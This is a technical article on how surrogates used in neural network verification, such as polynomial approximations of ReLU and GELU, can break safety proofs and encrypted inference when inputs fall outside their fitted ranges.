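# How approximations of neural networks can mislead safety verification outside their range

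## What a proof about a stand-in says about the real network

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Researchers apply it to networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, classify images and control vehicles. Engineers of safety-critical systems want a proof because it can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas testing checks one input at a time and cannot reach every case.

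Most networks are too complicated for a direct proof, so analysts often study something simpler instead. They may replace an activation function with a polynomial, whose error can grow fast outside the interval used to fit it, or bound the function between straight lines, or train a small classifier to imitate a large one. The simpler function is called the surrogate, and the network, component or sensor it replaces is called the original. To apply a result about the surrogate to the original, analysts need a transfer argument, which depends on how closely the two agree and on which inputs.

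### What the network computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron applies an activation function to it and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that the network is a fixed function f.

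The best-known activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns max(0, z) for a pre-activation z, so positive numbers stay unchanged and negative ones become zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is 3 − 0 = 3 when x = 3, and 0 − 3 = −3 when x = −3. The output always equals the input, but even for this simple network a proof has to treat positive and negative x separately, because each neuron's function bends at zero.

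Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, so GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) is about −0.16. Unlike the ReLU, it has no straight pieces that a proof could handle one at a time.

### What verification asks, and why it is hard

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set D of inputs called the declared domain, and a requirement on the output. The question is whether f(x) meets the requirement for every x in D. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice look for a counterexample, an x in D that breaks the requirement. If a verifier shows that none exists, it has proved that f meets the requirement on all of D.

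Researchers most often study local robustness. Here D contains every image within a small distance of one chosen photograph, and the classifier must give them all the photograph's correct label. Other requirements come from the physical task. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

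*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier can easily have one of these qualities without the other. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A program that searched for counterexamples for an hour and returned "proved" whenever it found none would be complete, but dangerous because it could also report false properties as proved. Safety arguments depend on soundness, which is always relative to the input set D, so a correct proof about D implies nothing about an input outside it.

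Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input or blocks it, so a plain case analysis of n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their algorithm could handle the network because many of the ReLUs were irrelevant to the property being checked, so it did not have to split them into cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is at least as hard for GELU and other smooth functions.

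Verification tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks that range from 100 parameters to 138 million. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. To build one of the benchmarks, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN, which later won the competition, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool left 2,994 of them undecided.

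Language models add another difficulty because their inputs are strings of tokens rather than points in a small box. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier that can only query the model and whose declared domain is "all prompts up to length n". In the worst case, such a verifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts to be sound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

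### Enclosures and fitted surrogates

Surrogates make these problems tractable, but they differ in what they guarantee. An enclosure consists of upper and lower bounds that provably contain the original everywhere in D. A fitted surrogate is close to the original on samples or on average, but has no proven bound.

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest enclosure, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that y₁ and y₂ share their inputs, so it adds their separate ranges of −2 to 2 and gets −4 to 4. This enclosure contains every value z can take, so it proves that z stays below 5. The method is incomplete as well as sound, because it has to return "unknown" when asked whether z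 stays below 3, although the answer is yes. The enclosure is also guaranteed only for the input ranges used to compute it. If x₁ is 3, for example, z is 6, which lies outside the enclosure.

DeepPAC, a tool from *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021), analyzes a network's robustness using a fitted surrogate. It samples inputs uniformly from a small region around an image, records the network's scores, and fits an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) to them, along with a margin λ. If the surrogate plus λ stays below the limit throughout the region, the tool declares the network robust there in a probabilistic sense. This means that, with confidence 1 − η, the surrogate and the network differ by more than λ on at most a fraction ε of the region. Li and colleagues say their model is "not a strictly sound over-approximation".

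In return, the method scales to large networks. The number of samples K must satisfy K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + m), where m is the number of adjustable values in the fitting problem. With m = 100, ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, about 21,400 samples are enough. The formula doesn't include the network's size, and Li and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with almost 37 million hidden neurons.

Some methods compute bounds in the form of an enclosure but rely on samples to do it. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), the interval for each neuron comes from the smallest and largest pre-activations in a sample. The final bounds are tighter, but they hold with high confidence instead of with certainty.

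### The worst-case transfer argument

Suppose the requirement is that an output stays below a limit c. Write g for the surrogate and f for the original. The argument has three premises:

1. The surrogate meets the requirement with margin m: g(x) ≤ c − m for every x in D.
2. The approximation error, the difference between f and g, is at most ε everywhere in D, and ε is smaller than m.
3. The inputs that the system meets in use lie in D.

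It follows that f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε ≤ c − m + ε, which is less than c. Suppose the surrogate's output never exceeds 0.8 in D, the limit is 1, and the error is at most 0.15. The margin is then 0.2, and the network's output is at most 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The error bound doesn't cover inputs outside D, so the surrogate may return 0.8 there while the network returns 0.3 or 40.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests the second premise by itself. It approximates a neural controller for a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear models, each covering its own region of positions and headings. For each region, the verifier must prove that the controller's output stays within a stated allowance of the linear model's prediction.

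Often the analyst knows the error of each layer's surrogate and needs the error at the output. A lemma in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) bounds it. Let δ be the largest error that one layer's surrogate introduces, and let α be the largest factor by which that surrogate layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The error after a layer is at most δ plus α times the error before it. With δ = 0.01 and α = 2 in every layer, three layers give 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.07. Ten layers give 10.23, which would exceed any margin in the example above. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may partly cancel. The lemma also requires each layer's error bound to hold "for all reachable inputs", meaning everything that the earlier layers can send it. Each layer's surrogate therefore has its own range, and inspecting the network's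 input doesn't show whether the pre-activations have left it.

### The average-case transfer argument

A fitted surrogate usually has no error bound that holds for every input, but its makers can measure how often it disagrees with the original network. Suppose both return a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and they differ on a fraction d of inputs drawn from a distribution P. The fraction on which they agree, 1 − d, is one measure of the surrogate's fidelity. If the surrogate's verdicts always meet some requirement, the original can violate that requirement on at most a fraction d of inputs from P.

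In use the inputs may follow another distribution, Q. This is distribution shift, and one way to measure its size is the total variation distance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. Let E be the set of inputs on which surrogate and original disagree. Then

Q(E) = P(E) + [Q(E) − P(E)]

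Q(E) ≤ d + TV(P, Q).

With d = 1% and a distance of 0.3, the stand-in and the real network may disagree on as much as 31% of inputs. This happens when the shift moves 30 percentage points of probability from inputs where they agree to inputs where they disagree, so the measured disagreement accounts for only 1 of the 31 points.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) traces the simplest form of this bound to Ben-David and colleagues and calls it over-pessimistic, because it allows the error set to be any set. This is a good objection, since real models err in more limited patterns, and Ben-David and colleagues went on to derive a distance that takes the class of models into account. The 31% figure is probably far too pessimistic as a forecast for an ordinary change of conditions. The objection is much weaker when somebody is choosing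 inputs to find disagreement, since that person is aiming at E.

Distribution shift weakens other statistical guarantees in the same way. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), keeping a given confidence level through a shift of total variation τ requires a level τ higher before the shift. To keep 95% through a shift of 0.03, the analyst calibrates at 98%. Under a shift of 0.3, no guarantee of 70% or more is possible. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which studies when to halt an optimisation program, has a theorem with the same subtraction.

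Total variation can also measure how far a surrogate's outputs are from the original's. Agarwal and colleagues turn a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to every string. They fit the automaton on strings up to a chosen length. They then use a separate statistical test to check whether two distributions over strings are within a tolerance of each other, with distance defined as twice the total variation. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the automaton produces a forbidden phrase with probability 0.1%. If the two distributions are that close, the transformer produces the phrase with probability at most 1.1%. For a rare event, the tolerance can contribute more to this bound than the automaton's own probability does.

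### How the premises fail

Even when a method is sound, its error bound can be wrong because the program that implements it has bugs, and these are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore tested verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs and to resist the usual searches for counterexamples everywhere else, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. The test exposed false proofs by three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues also describe the 2023 competition, in which the Marabou team reported 100% of one benchmark as verified. No other entrant could produce a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

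Verification tools still make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools. The winner had one and solved 3,164 instances in the same track, while a tool that its developer describes as an early implementation had 955. An occasional error from a mature tool is a small concern compared with the other ways a transfer argument can fail.

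Inputs, including those to a single layer, may fall outside D. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study simplified replacements for parts of language models. They call a replacement δ-equivalent if none of its output numbers differs from the original's by more than δ anywhere on a stated set. To bound δ, they combine the original and the replacement into one network that computes their difference, then run a verifier on it. This works for the layers of GPT-2, a small older language model, and establishes the error premise on the stated set. But verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff drew each set around sampled activations instead of deriving it from everything the earlier layers can produce. At one layer, they report that the set is five times too small for a proof about the full model, so the worst-case argument there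 has its second premise but still lacks its third.

The inputs a network receives in use may drift from the distribution the guarantee assumes, or may never have resembled it. A toy example in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) has a network with 784 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a guarantee with an error rate of one in ten thousand. The training and calibration samples are drawn uniformly from the cube of all possible inputs, so they look like static when displayed as pixels. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that cube, so the distance between the two distributions is close to 1 and the average-case bound is vacuous for photographs.

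The analysis may also model the wrong object. Verifiers generally reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes results depend on the precision and the order of additions. Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for the exact network does not guarantee soundness for the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the computing environment, and every verifier they tested wrongly certified some of them. These networks were deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often the difference matters in networks that weren't designed to exploit it. A similar mismatch arises when an analysis treats a model of a camera as the camera itself.

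In most of these cases, nothing visible happens when an input leaves the declared domain D. The network and its surrogate both return an output for any list of numbers of the right length, and D is stated in the proof but usually appears nowhere in the running program. The proof stays correct, and the program raises no error. In this kind of silent failure, the guarantee no longer applies, but the system keeps returning outputs or verdicts that have the same format and look much the same as before.

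Researchers also use the phrase more loosely, for any fault that the usual measurements miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a deployed system whose accuracy held at 0.86 to 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Measuring diversity was enough to reveal that fault. But an input outside D can produce an output of 0.7, which is under the limit of 1, and no measurement of that output will show that the proof doesn't cover the input.

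## How a polynomial's error grows outside its interval

Polynomials are among the simplest surrogates for an activation function. A polynomial in x is a sum of multiples of powers of x, and its degree is the highest power in it. Computing one takes only addition and multiplication, which suits servers that run networks on encrypted data, because CKKS, the standard encryption scheme for this, offers almost no other operations (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*). *AMITE* (Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj, 2020) instead uses polynomials for verification, to bound a network's outputs and to test whether two networks are equivalent. Both uses replace the activation function with a polynomial and keep the weights, so the approximation range is an interval of pre-activations.

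### Three ways to fit a polynomial

A Taylor expansion matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, the expansion at zero begins v − v³/3 + 2v⁵/15. Sanchirico and colleagues note that this expansion is valid only when v lies within π/2, or about 1.57, of zero. At v = 2 the true value is 0.96, but the Taylor polynomials of degree 5, 7 and 9 give 3.6, −3.3 and 7.9, so adding terms makes the answer worse. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there.

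Least-squares fitting finds the polynomial coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors at a set of inputs spread over an interval. Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, describe it as a common approach. For ReLU on [−3, 3], the least-squares quadratic is about 0.156x² + 0.5x + 0.281. Its root-mean-square error is 0.11, but its largest error, at zero, is 0.28.

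Minimax fitting makes the largest error as small as possible. The best quadratic for ReLU on [−3, 3] in this sense is

p(x) = x²/6 + x/2 + 3/16.

Its largest error is 3/16, or 0.1875, and its root-mean-square error is 0.13. It is slightly worse than the least-squares fit on average, but the worst-case transfer argument depends on the largest error.

The error of p alternates between +0.1875 and −0.1875 at the points −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. This proves that p is the best quadratic, because a better one would have to lie below p where p is too high and above p where p is too low. The difference between the two would then cross zero at least four times, but that difference is at most quadratic and can cross zero only twice. A cubic can cross zero only three times, so no cubic does better either.

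In general, a polynomial of degree n is the best fit exactly when its error reaches its greatest size at n + 2 or more points, with alternating signs. The Remez algorithm, which dates from 1934, searches for this pattern:

1. Choose n + 2 points in the interval.
2. Solve for the polynomial whose errors at those points are equal in size and alternate in sign.
3. Find where the polynomial's error is actually largest, and move the points there.
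4. Repeat until the largest error is no bigger than the errors at the chosen points.

Kern and colleagues found the results roughly twice as precise as those of Chebyshev interpolation, a simpler method that passes a polynomial through a fixed set of points. In *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*, Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues split [−2, 2] into three parts and fitted tanh with a polynomial of degree 5 on each. The error stayed below 0.0004, with a proved bound. However, they had trouble with ReLU near its bend.

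None of these methods places any condition on the polynomial outside the interval.

### How accurate the fit is inside

Raising a polynomial's degree reduces its error on ReLU only slowly. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and x/2 is already a polynomial, so the error comes entirely from approximating |x|. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (Gosea and Antoulas, 2020) recounts the history of this problem, which de la Vallée-Poussin posed in 1908. Bernstein showed that the best polynomial of degree n has an error of about 0.28/n on [−1, 1] when n is large. The error for ReLU is half that and grows in proportion to the interval's width, so on [−r, r] it is about 0.14r/n. On [−3, 3] the formula gives 0.21 for a quadratic, close to the true 0.1875. Reaching an error of 0.001 on the same interval would take a degree of about 420.

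A ratio of two polynomials approximates |x| far more accurately than a single polynomial does. Its error falls like 8e^(−π√n), which is about 0.000006 at n = 20, compared with 0.014 for a single polynomial. But computing the ratio requires division, which CKKS doesn't provide.

Smooth functions are much easier to fit, for a reason that involves complex numbers. Complex numbers form a plane, with the real numbers along its horizontal axis. The formula for a smooth function usually works in part of this plane too, but it may break down at certain points. For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), divides by zero at πi and −πi, which lie about 3.14 units above and below zero.

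To see how this affects a fit, rescale the interval to [−1, 1] and draw an ellipse around it with foci at −1 and 1. This is a Bernstein ellipse, and its size ρ is its half-width plus its half-height. If the function has no breakdown point inside the ellipse or on its edge, a polynomial of degree n can achieve an error of at most

4Mρ^(−n)/(ρ − 1),

where M is the function's largest size on the ellipse. Each extra degree therefore divides the bound by ρ. For the sigmoid on [−3, 3], ρ can be almost 2.5, and about 8 more degrees reduce the error a thousandfold. On [−10, 10] the breakdown points are closer to the interval relative to its length, ρ is at most 1.36, and the same improvement takes about 22 degrees.

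GELU has no breakdown points, so ρ can be arbitrarily large, although M grows with it. ReLU has a kink inside the interval, so no ellipse around the interval will work. On [−3, 3], a polynomial of degree 10 can match GELU to within 0.0004, while the best one for ReLU is off by about 0.04.

The difference carries over to whole networks. Kern and colleagues put polynomials of degree 119 into GELU and ReLU versions of a handwritten-digit classifier with four hidden layers. They proved that the outputs could change by at most 0.0003 in the GELU version and 2.93 in the ReLU version.

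GELU loses much of this advantage on wide intervals, because at that scale its curve looks like ReLU's bend. *MOAI* (2026), which describes a system for running transformers on encrypted data, cites a result that the polynomial's degree must grow at least in proportion to R to keep a fixed maximum error on [−R, R]. Choosing a very wide interval to be safe therefore takes a lot of computation.

### How fast the error can grow outside

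The growth limit uses a family of polynomials named after Chebyshev. Between −1 and 1, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n is T_n(x) = cos(n arccos x), which swings between −1 and 1. For x above 1, it is

T_n(x) = ½[(x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ + (x − √(x² − 1))ⁿ].

If a polynomial p of degree n stays between −M and M on [−1, 1], then |p(x)| ≤ M|T_n(x)| at any x outside the interval, where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. Epstein, Fryklund and Jiang (2022) quote this growth theorem in *An accurate and efficient scheme for function extensions on smooth domains*. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about p, because the polynomial M·T_n reaches it.

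At x = 2, twice as far from the centre as the edge, T_2 is 7 and T_8 is 18,817. Each extra degree multiplies the limit there by about 3.7. Even at x = 1.1, T_8 is 17 and the limit for degree 119 is more than 10²².

The theorem gives a worst case, and a particular polynomial may stay well below it. The quadratic p is never larger than 3.1875 on [−3, 3]. The input 6 is twice as far from zero as the edge of the interval, so by the theorem p(6) is at most 7 × 3.1875, or about 22.3. The actual value is 36/6 + 6/2 + 3/16, or about 9.19. ReLU gives 6, so the error is about 3.19, 17 times the largest error inside the interval.

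Accuracy inside the interval is a poor guide to accuracy outside it. Two polynomials of degree 8 that both match the original to within 0.001 on the interval differ by at most 0.002 there. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most 8, so at twice the range it could reach 0.002 × 18,817, or about 38. A test confined to the interval could pass both polynomials, although at least one would then be off by about 19 or more at that point.

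A higher degree helps inside because each extra coefficient gives the fit more freedom. Outside, the same coefficients multiply higher powers of x, and nothing in the fit controls how those terms add up. The best polynomial of degree 4 for ReLU on [−3, 3] is about

−0.0197x⁴ + 0.3217x² + 0.5x + 0.1014.

Its largest error inside the interval is 0.10, a little over half the quadratic's. At x = 6 it gives −10.9, an error of 16.9, which is more than five times the quadratic's. The error can also grow this way when the function being approximated is smooth. The standard Chebyshev fit of degree 10 to GELU on [−3, 3] has an error below 0.0004 inside the interval, but at x = 6 it gives about 350.

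Some smooth functions can be extrapolated a limited distance beyond the interval. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) studies how to do this from slightly inaccurate samples. Raising the polynomial's degree shrinks one part of the error but exponentially increases the part caused by the inaccurate samples, so the best degree balances the two. Accuracy then decreases gradually outside the interval and is lost at the tip of the largest Bernstein ellipse. For the sigmoid fitted on [−3, 3], the tip is at about 4.3. If the samples are accurate to one part in a million, the error at 3.6 is roughly 0.01, apart from constant factors. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other method can do substantially better in general. In principle, GELU has no such limit, since a polynomial with exact coefficients and a high enough degree would give the right value at 6. ReLU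 has no Bernstein ellipse, so this argument doesn't extend its range at all.

A narrower interval gives a better fit for most pre-activations, which tend to cluster near zero, but leaves more of them outside. *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2019) reports that matching the interval to the data's range did not always give the best results. But as the polynomial's degree rose, values outside the interval caused large errors and noticeably worsened the network's performance.

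### What happens over several layers

In a network, the output of one polynomial becomes part of the input to the next. If three layers each have one neuron with weight 1 and bias 0, the true value for an input of 6 is 6 after every ReLU layer. With the quadratic surrogate p, the value is 9.19 after one layer, 18.85 after two and about 68.8 after three. A fourth layer would give about 824, and a fifth about 114,000.

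For large inputs the x² term dominates, so each layer roughly squares the value and divides it by 6. Degrees multiply when layers are composed, so three quadratic layers form a polynomial of degree 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and ten form one of degree 1,024. Four layers of degree 119 have a combined degree of about 200 million. *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (2024) notes this exponential growth and warns that a single out-of-range value can ruin the entire computation.

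The lemma on layer-by-layer errors from the previous section gives a modest error bound as long as every value stays in [−3, 3]. The slope of p at x is x/3 + 1/2, which is at most 1.5 on that interval, so the error after three layers is at most 0.1875 × (1 + 1.5 + 2.25), or about 0.89. Outside the interval, the slope, which multiplies the errors from earlier layers, grows with the values. At 18.85 it is 6.8.

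A value can also start inside the range and drift out. An input of 3, at the edge of the range, becomes 3.19, then 3.47, then 3.94. In this small network, any starting value above about 2.56 grows at every layer. The original network's ranges would therefore be too narrow, so Kern and colleagues compute each layer's range for the network with polynomials in it, including the errors from earlier layers.

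Real networks have many neurons per layer, and their weights may shrink or enlarge a value, so the three-layer example doesn't predict how they will behave. But the same kind of runaway growth does occur in practice. Diaa and colleagues trained a three-layer image classifier whose activation function was a polynomial of degree 4, fitted to ReLU on [−5, 5]. For a while, many inputs were out of range but the outputs still resembled ReLU's. Then one value in the first layer went too far outside the range, and the last activation function returned about −2,000. One training step later, the numbers were so large that the weights became undefined. A negative output is expected, since the x⁴ term in such a fit has a negative coefficient. With the best polynomial of degree 4 for that range, an input of about 27 is enough to produce −2,000.

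This happened during training, where a large output also produces a large correction to the weights. In a finished network, the weights are fixed and the growth comes from composition alone. This growth has caused measurable failures in encrypted inference.

### Surrogates with straight tails

Using one polynomial for every input makes the error grow outside the interval. Any polynomial of degree 2 or more eventually grows at least as fast as x², while ReLU and GELU approach straight lines on both sides. Different coefficients can delay the divergence but not prevent it.

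A surrogate can instead use a polynomial in the middle and straight lines outside. *EncFormer* (2026) does this for GELU, with a polynomial of degree 4 between −2.7 and 2.7. Its surrogate returns x above 2.7 and 0 below −2.7. The error in these tails is largest next to the joins, at about 0.009, and shrinks towards zero further out. Kern and colleagues built a more precise version from six polynomial pieces and two straight tails, and proved that it is within 10⁻¹⁰ of GELU for every x. They use it only as a reference when fitting the polynomials that they run on encrypted data.

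Straight tails can also have the wrong slope. The table shows an input of 6 passing through the example's three layers. Two of the surrogates use p up to 3 and a straight line after that. The first line keeps p's slope at 3, which is 1.5, and the second uses ReLU's slope of 1.

| Activation function | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best quadratic | 9.19 | 18.85 | 68.8 |
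| Best polynomial of degree 4 | −10.9 | −245 | −71 million |
| Quadratic, then a line of slope 1.5 | 7.69 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Quadratic, then a line of slope 1 | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.56 |

With slope 1.5, the error still grows with each layer, but doubling a large input only about doubles the error. With slope 1, the error beyond the edge is a constant 0.1875 per layer. An analyst who knows a tail's slope can bound the error for inputs well outside the approximation range, but the equivalent bound for a high-degree polynomial soon becomes too large to use.

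A drawback of straight tails is that the program has to decide which piece applies to each input. *EncFormer* makes this comparison with a cryptographic protocol between two parties. CKKS has no comparison operation, so a program that uses CKKS alone has to approximate the decision with polynomials too. *MOAI* criticises an earlier system, NEXUS, on this point. NEXUS multiplies each piece by a switch that should be 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others, but an approximate switch gives a small number instead of 0. One of the pieces has degree 6, and the observed inputs went down to −20. The sixth power of −20 is 64 million, so if that term had a coefficient of 0.01, a switch of 0.00001 would still add 6.4 to the output. The program's output can therefore contain part of the polynomial's growth even though the surrogate is defined with straight tails.

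Another remedy is to squeeze a wide range of inputs into the interval before applying the main polynomial. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes domain extension polynomials, which do this while leaving values near the centre almost unchanged. Applying several in a row widens the usable range further, without having to fit one polynomial to all of it. However, because domain extension polynomials are themselves polynomials, their values start to grow beyond the extended range.

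## Polynomial networks that meet inputs beyond their sampled ranges

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A client encrypts a photograph or a prompt, and the server runs its network on the encrypted numbers and returns an answer that only the client can decrypt. *Crypto-Nets* (2014) proposed doing this with an existing neural network by approximating the network with a polynomial and evaluating the polynomial on the encrypted data.

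CKKS packs a list of numbers into one ciphertext, or encrypted message, and supports three operations on such lists: addition, entry-by-entry multiplication, and rotation, which moves every entry by the same number of places. To compute a network's weighted sums, a program multiplies the inputs by the weights, lines up the products by rotation and adds them. It can't compute ReLU or GELU this way because additions and multiplications produce only polynomials, so engineers have to replace each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate on a range chosen in advance.

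Engineers train and test the original network but deploy the polynomial network as its surrogate, whereas most verification work uses a surrogate only to analyze the original, which is the network deployed. The accuracy measured on the original therefore has to carry over to the polynomial network. When a pre-activation leaves its sampled range, the bad value goes into the answer that the user receives.

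### How engineers choose the ranges

Designers usually set the range by running the network on sample data and recording the smallest and largest pre-activations. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) used a range of the form [−B, B] and confirmed by numerical analysis that B was large enough. *Orion* (2023), a software framework for encrypted networks, automates the process by computing a scaling factor for each layer from the whole training set. Engineers had previously tracked the largest values by hand. Many designers then widen the sampled range by a safety factor, and Kern and colleagues cite *Orion* for doubling it.

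Polynomial versions of language models also rely on sampled ranges. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, which took about six minutes on one GPU. They set the ranges by multiplying the extremes observed on sample text by 1.2. To check whether ranges carry over between kinds of text, they compared the 99th percentile of the values entering each function on two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4. The median ratio was 1.0, although some layers deviated. This is reassuring about typical values, but the 99th percentile leaves out the largest 1%, which are the values that could fall outside the range. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't guarantee that every input stays inside.

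Extreme values can lie far from the common ones. *ROSETTA* (2026), which uses lookup tables in place of polynomials, profiled the same model on five datasets. An interval of [−32, 32] covered the common case, but the widest observed values needed [−128, 128]. If a calibration sample missed the wide cases, widening the sampled range by a factor of 1.2, or even two, would not cover them.

Engineers keep the ranges narrow because a wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree for the same accuracy. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels in the ciphertext, so a higher degree needs more levels, and restoring them requires a slow operation called bootstrapping. Fan and colleagues chose a sampled range even where they had a proved one. One step of their softmax, the function that turns attention scores into probabilities, takes an input that must lie between 1/n and n for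 n scores, provided the scores themselves are in range. For 128 scores, that is between 0.008 and 128. They fitted the polynomial to the narrower range they had measured, with a safety factor, because covering the proved interval would have raised the degree.

An input even modestly outside the fitted range can produce a large error. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* gives the example of a degree-14 polynomial fitted to ReLU on [−1, 1]. At 1.5, where ReLU equals 1.5, the polynomial is off by about 4,090.

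### What an overflow event does

In a May 2026 paper, Kern and colleagues define an overflow event as a legitimate input that pushes at least one pre-activation, in any layer of the polynomial network, outside the range chosen for it. A single out-of-range neuron can ruin the network's answer. Its oversized output enters the next layer's weighted sums and may push many neurons there out of range at once, and each of those neurons applies its own polynomial.

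The CKKS encryption scheme makes the problem worse because it stores numbers modulo a large number Q, so a value that grows too large wraps around. If Q were 1,000, the scheme could represent values from −500 to 499, and a value of 600 would come back as −400. CKKS also encodes a list of numbers as the coefficients of one polynomial, and every coefficient depends on every number in the list, so a single huge entry can corrupt all the others. A value slightly outside its sampled range may do no harm, because Q leaves some room for larger values.

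The server cannot detect any of this because it handles only ciphertexts, which look equally random whether or not the numbers inside are sensible, and the computation always returns some ciphertext. The program also cannot check whether a value is within its range as it runs, since CKKS cannot compare numbers. Only the client can detect the failure, by decrypting the result and finding that it is corrupted or cannot be decoded.

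### How often it happens

To measure the problem, Kern and colleagues built encrypted versions of several GELU networks with sampled ranges and tested them on data that had not been used to choose those ranges. They first tested the new data unaltered, then searched for small changes that would cause an overflow. The search starts from a real image and rotates it, shifts it or adds faint noise, using gradients to push the pre-activations as far as possible from the middle of their ranges. It uses the original network's gradients because the polynomial network's are numerically unstable. The original is a good substitute because the two networks behave almost identically until a value leaves its range.

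The networks covered three tasks:

- **Credit.** A small network predicts creditworthiness from 23 features in the HELOC dataset. Half of the data set the ranges and the other half tested them. The search could change each feature by 15% of its range.
- **Digits.** A classifier with four hidden layers has ranges sampled on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test used USPS, another digit collection in the same format. The search could rotate a digit by 23°, shift it by 20% and change each pixel by 2% of full brightness.
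- **Photographs.** Two classifiers have ranges sampled on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The test used CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected later to match it. The search could rotate a photograph by 17° and change each pixel by 6%. Kern and colleagues call the larger network "deeper", although both have four hidden layers and the larger one differs in having wider ones.

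| Network with sampled ranges | Overflows on unaltered test data | Overflows after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0% | 0.05% |
| Digits | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| Photographs, smaller network | 0% | 0.10% |
| Photographs, larger network | 0% | 46.70% |

The digit result is the best evidence that overflows happen by accident. Nobody altered the USPS digits or selected them to cause overflows, but about one in 19 still fell outside the sampled ranges. A user who sends digits from a different scanner could cause overflows in much the same way.

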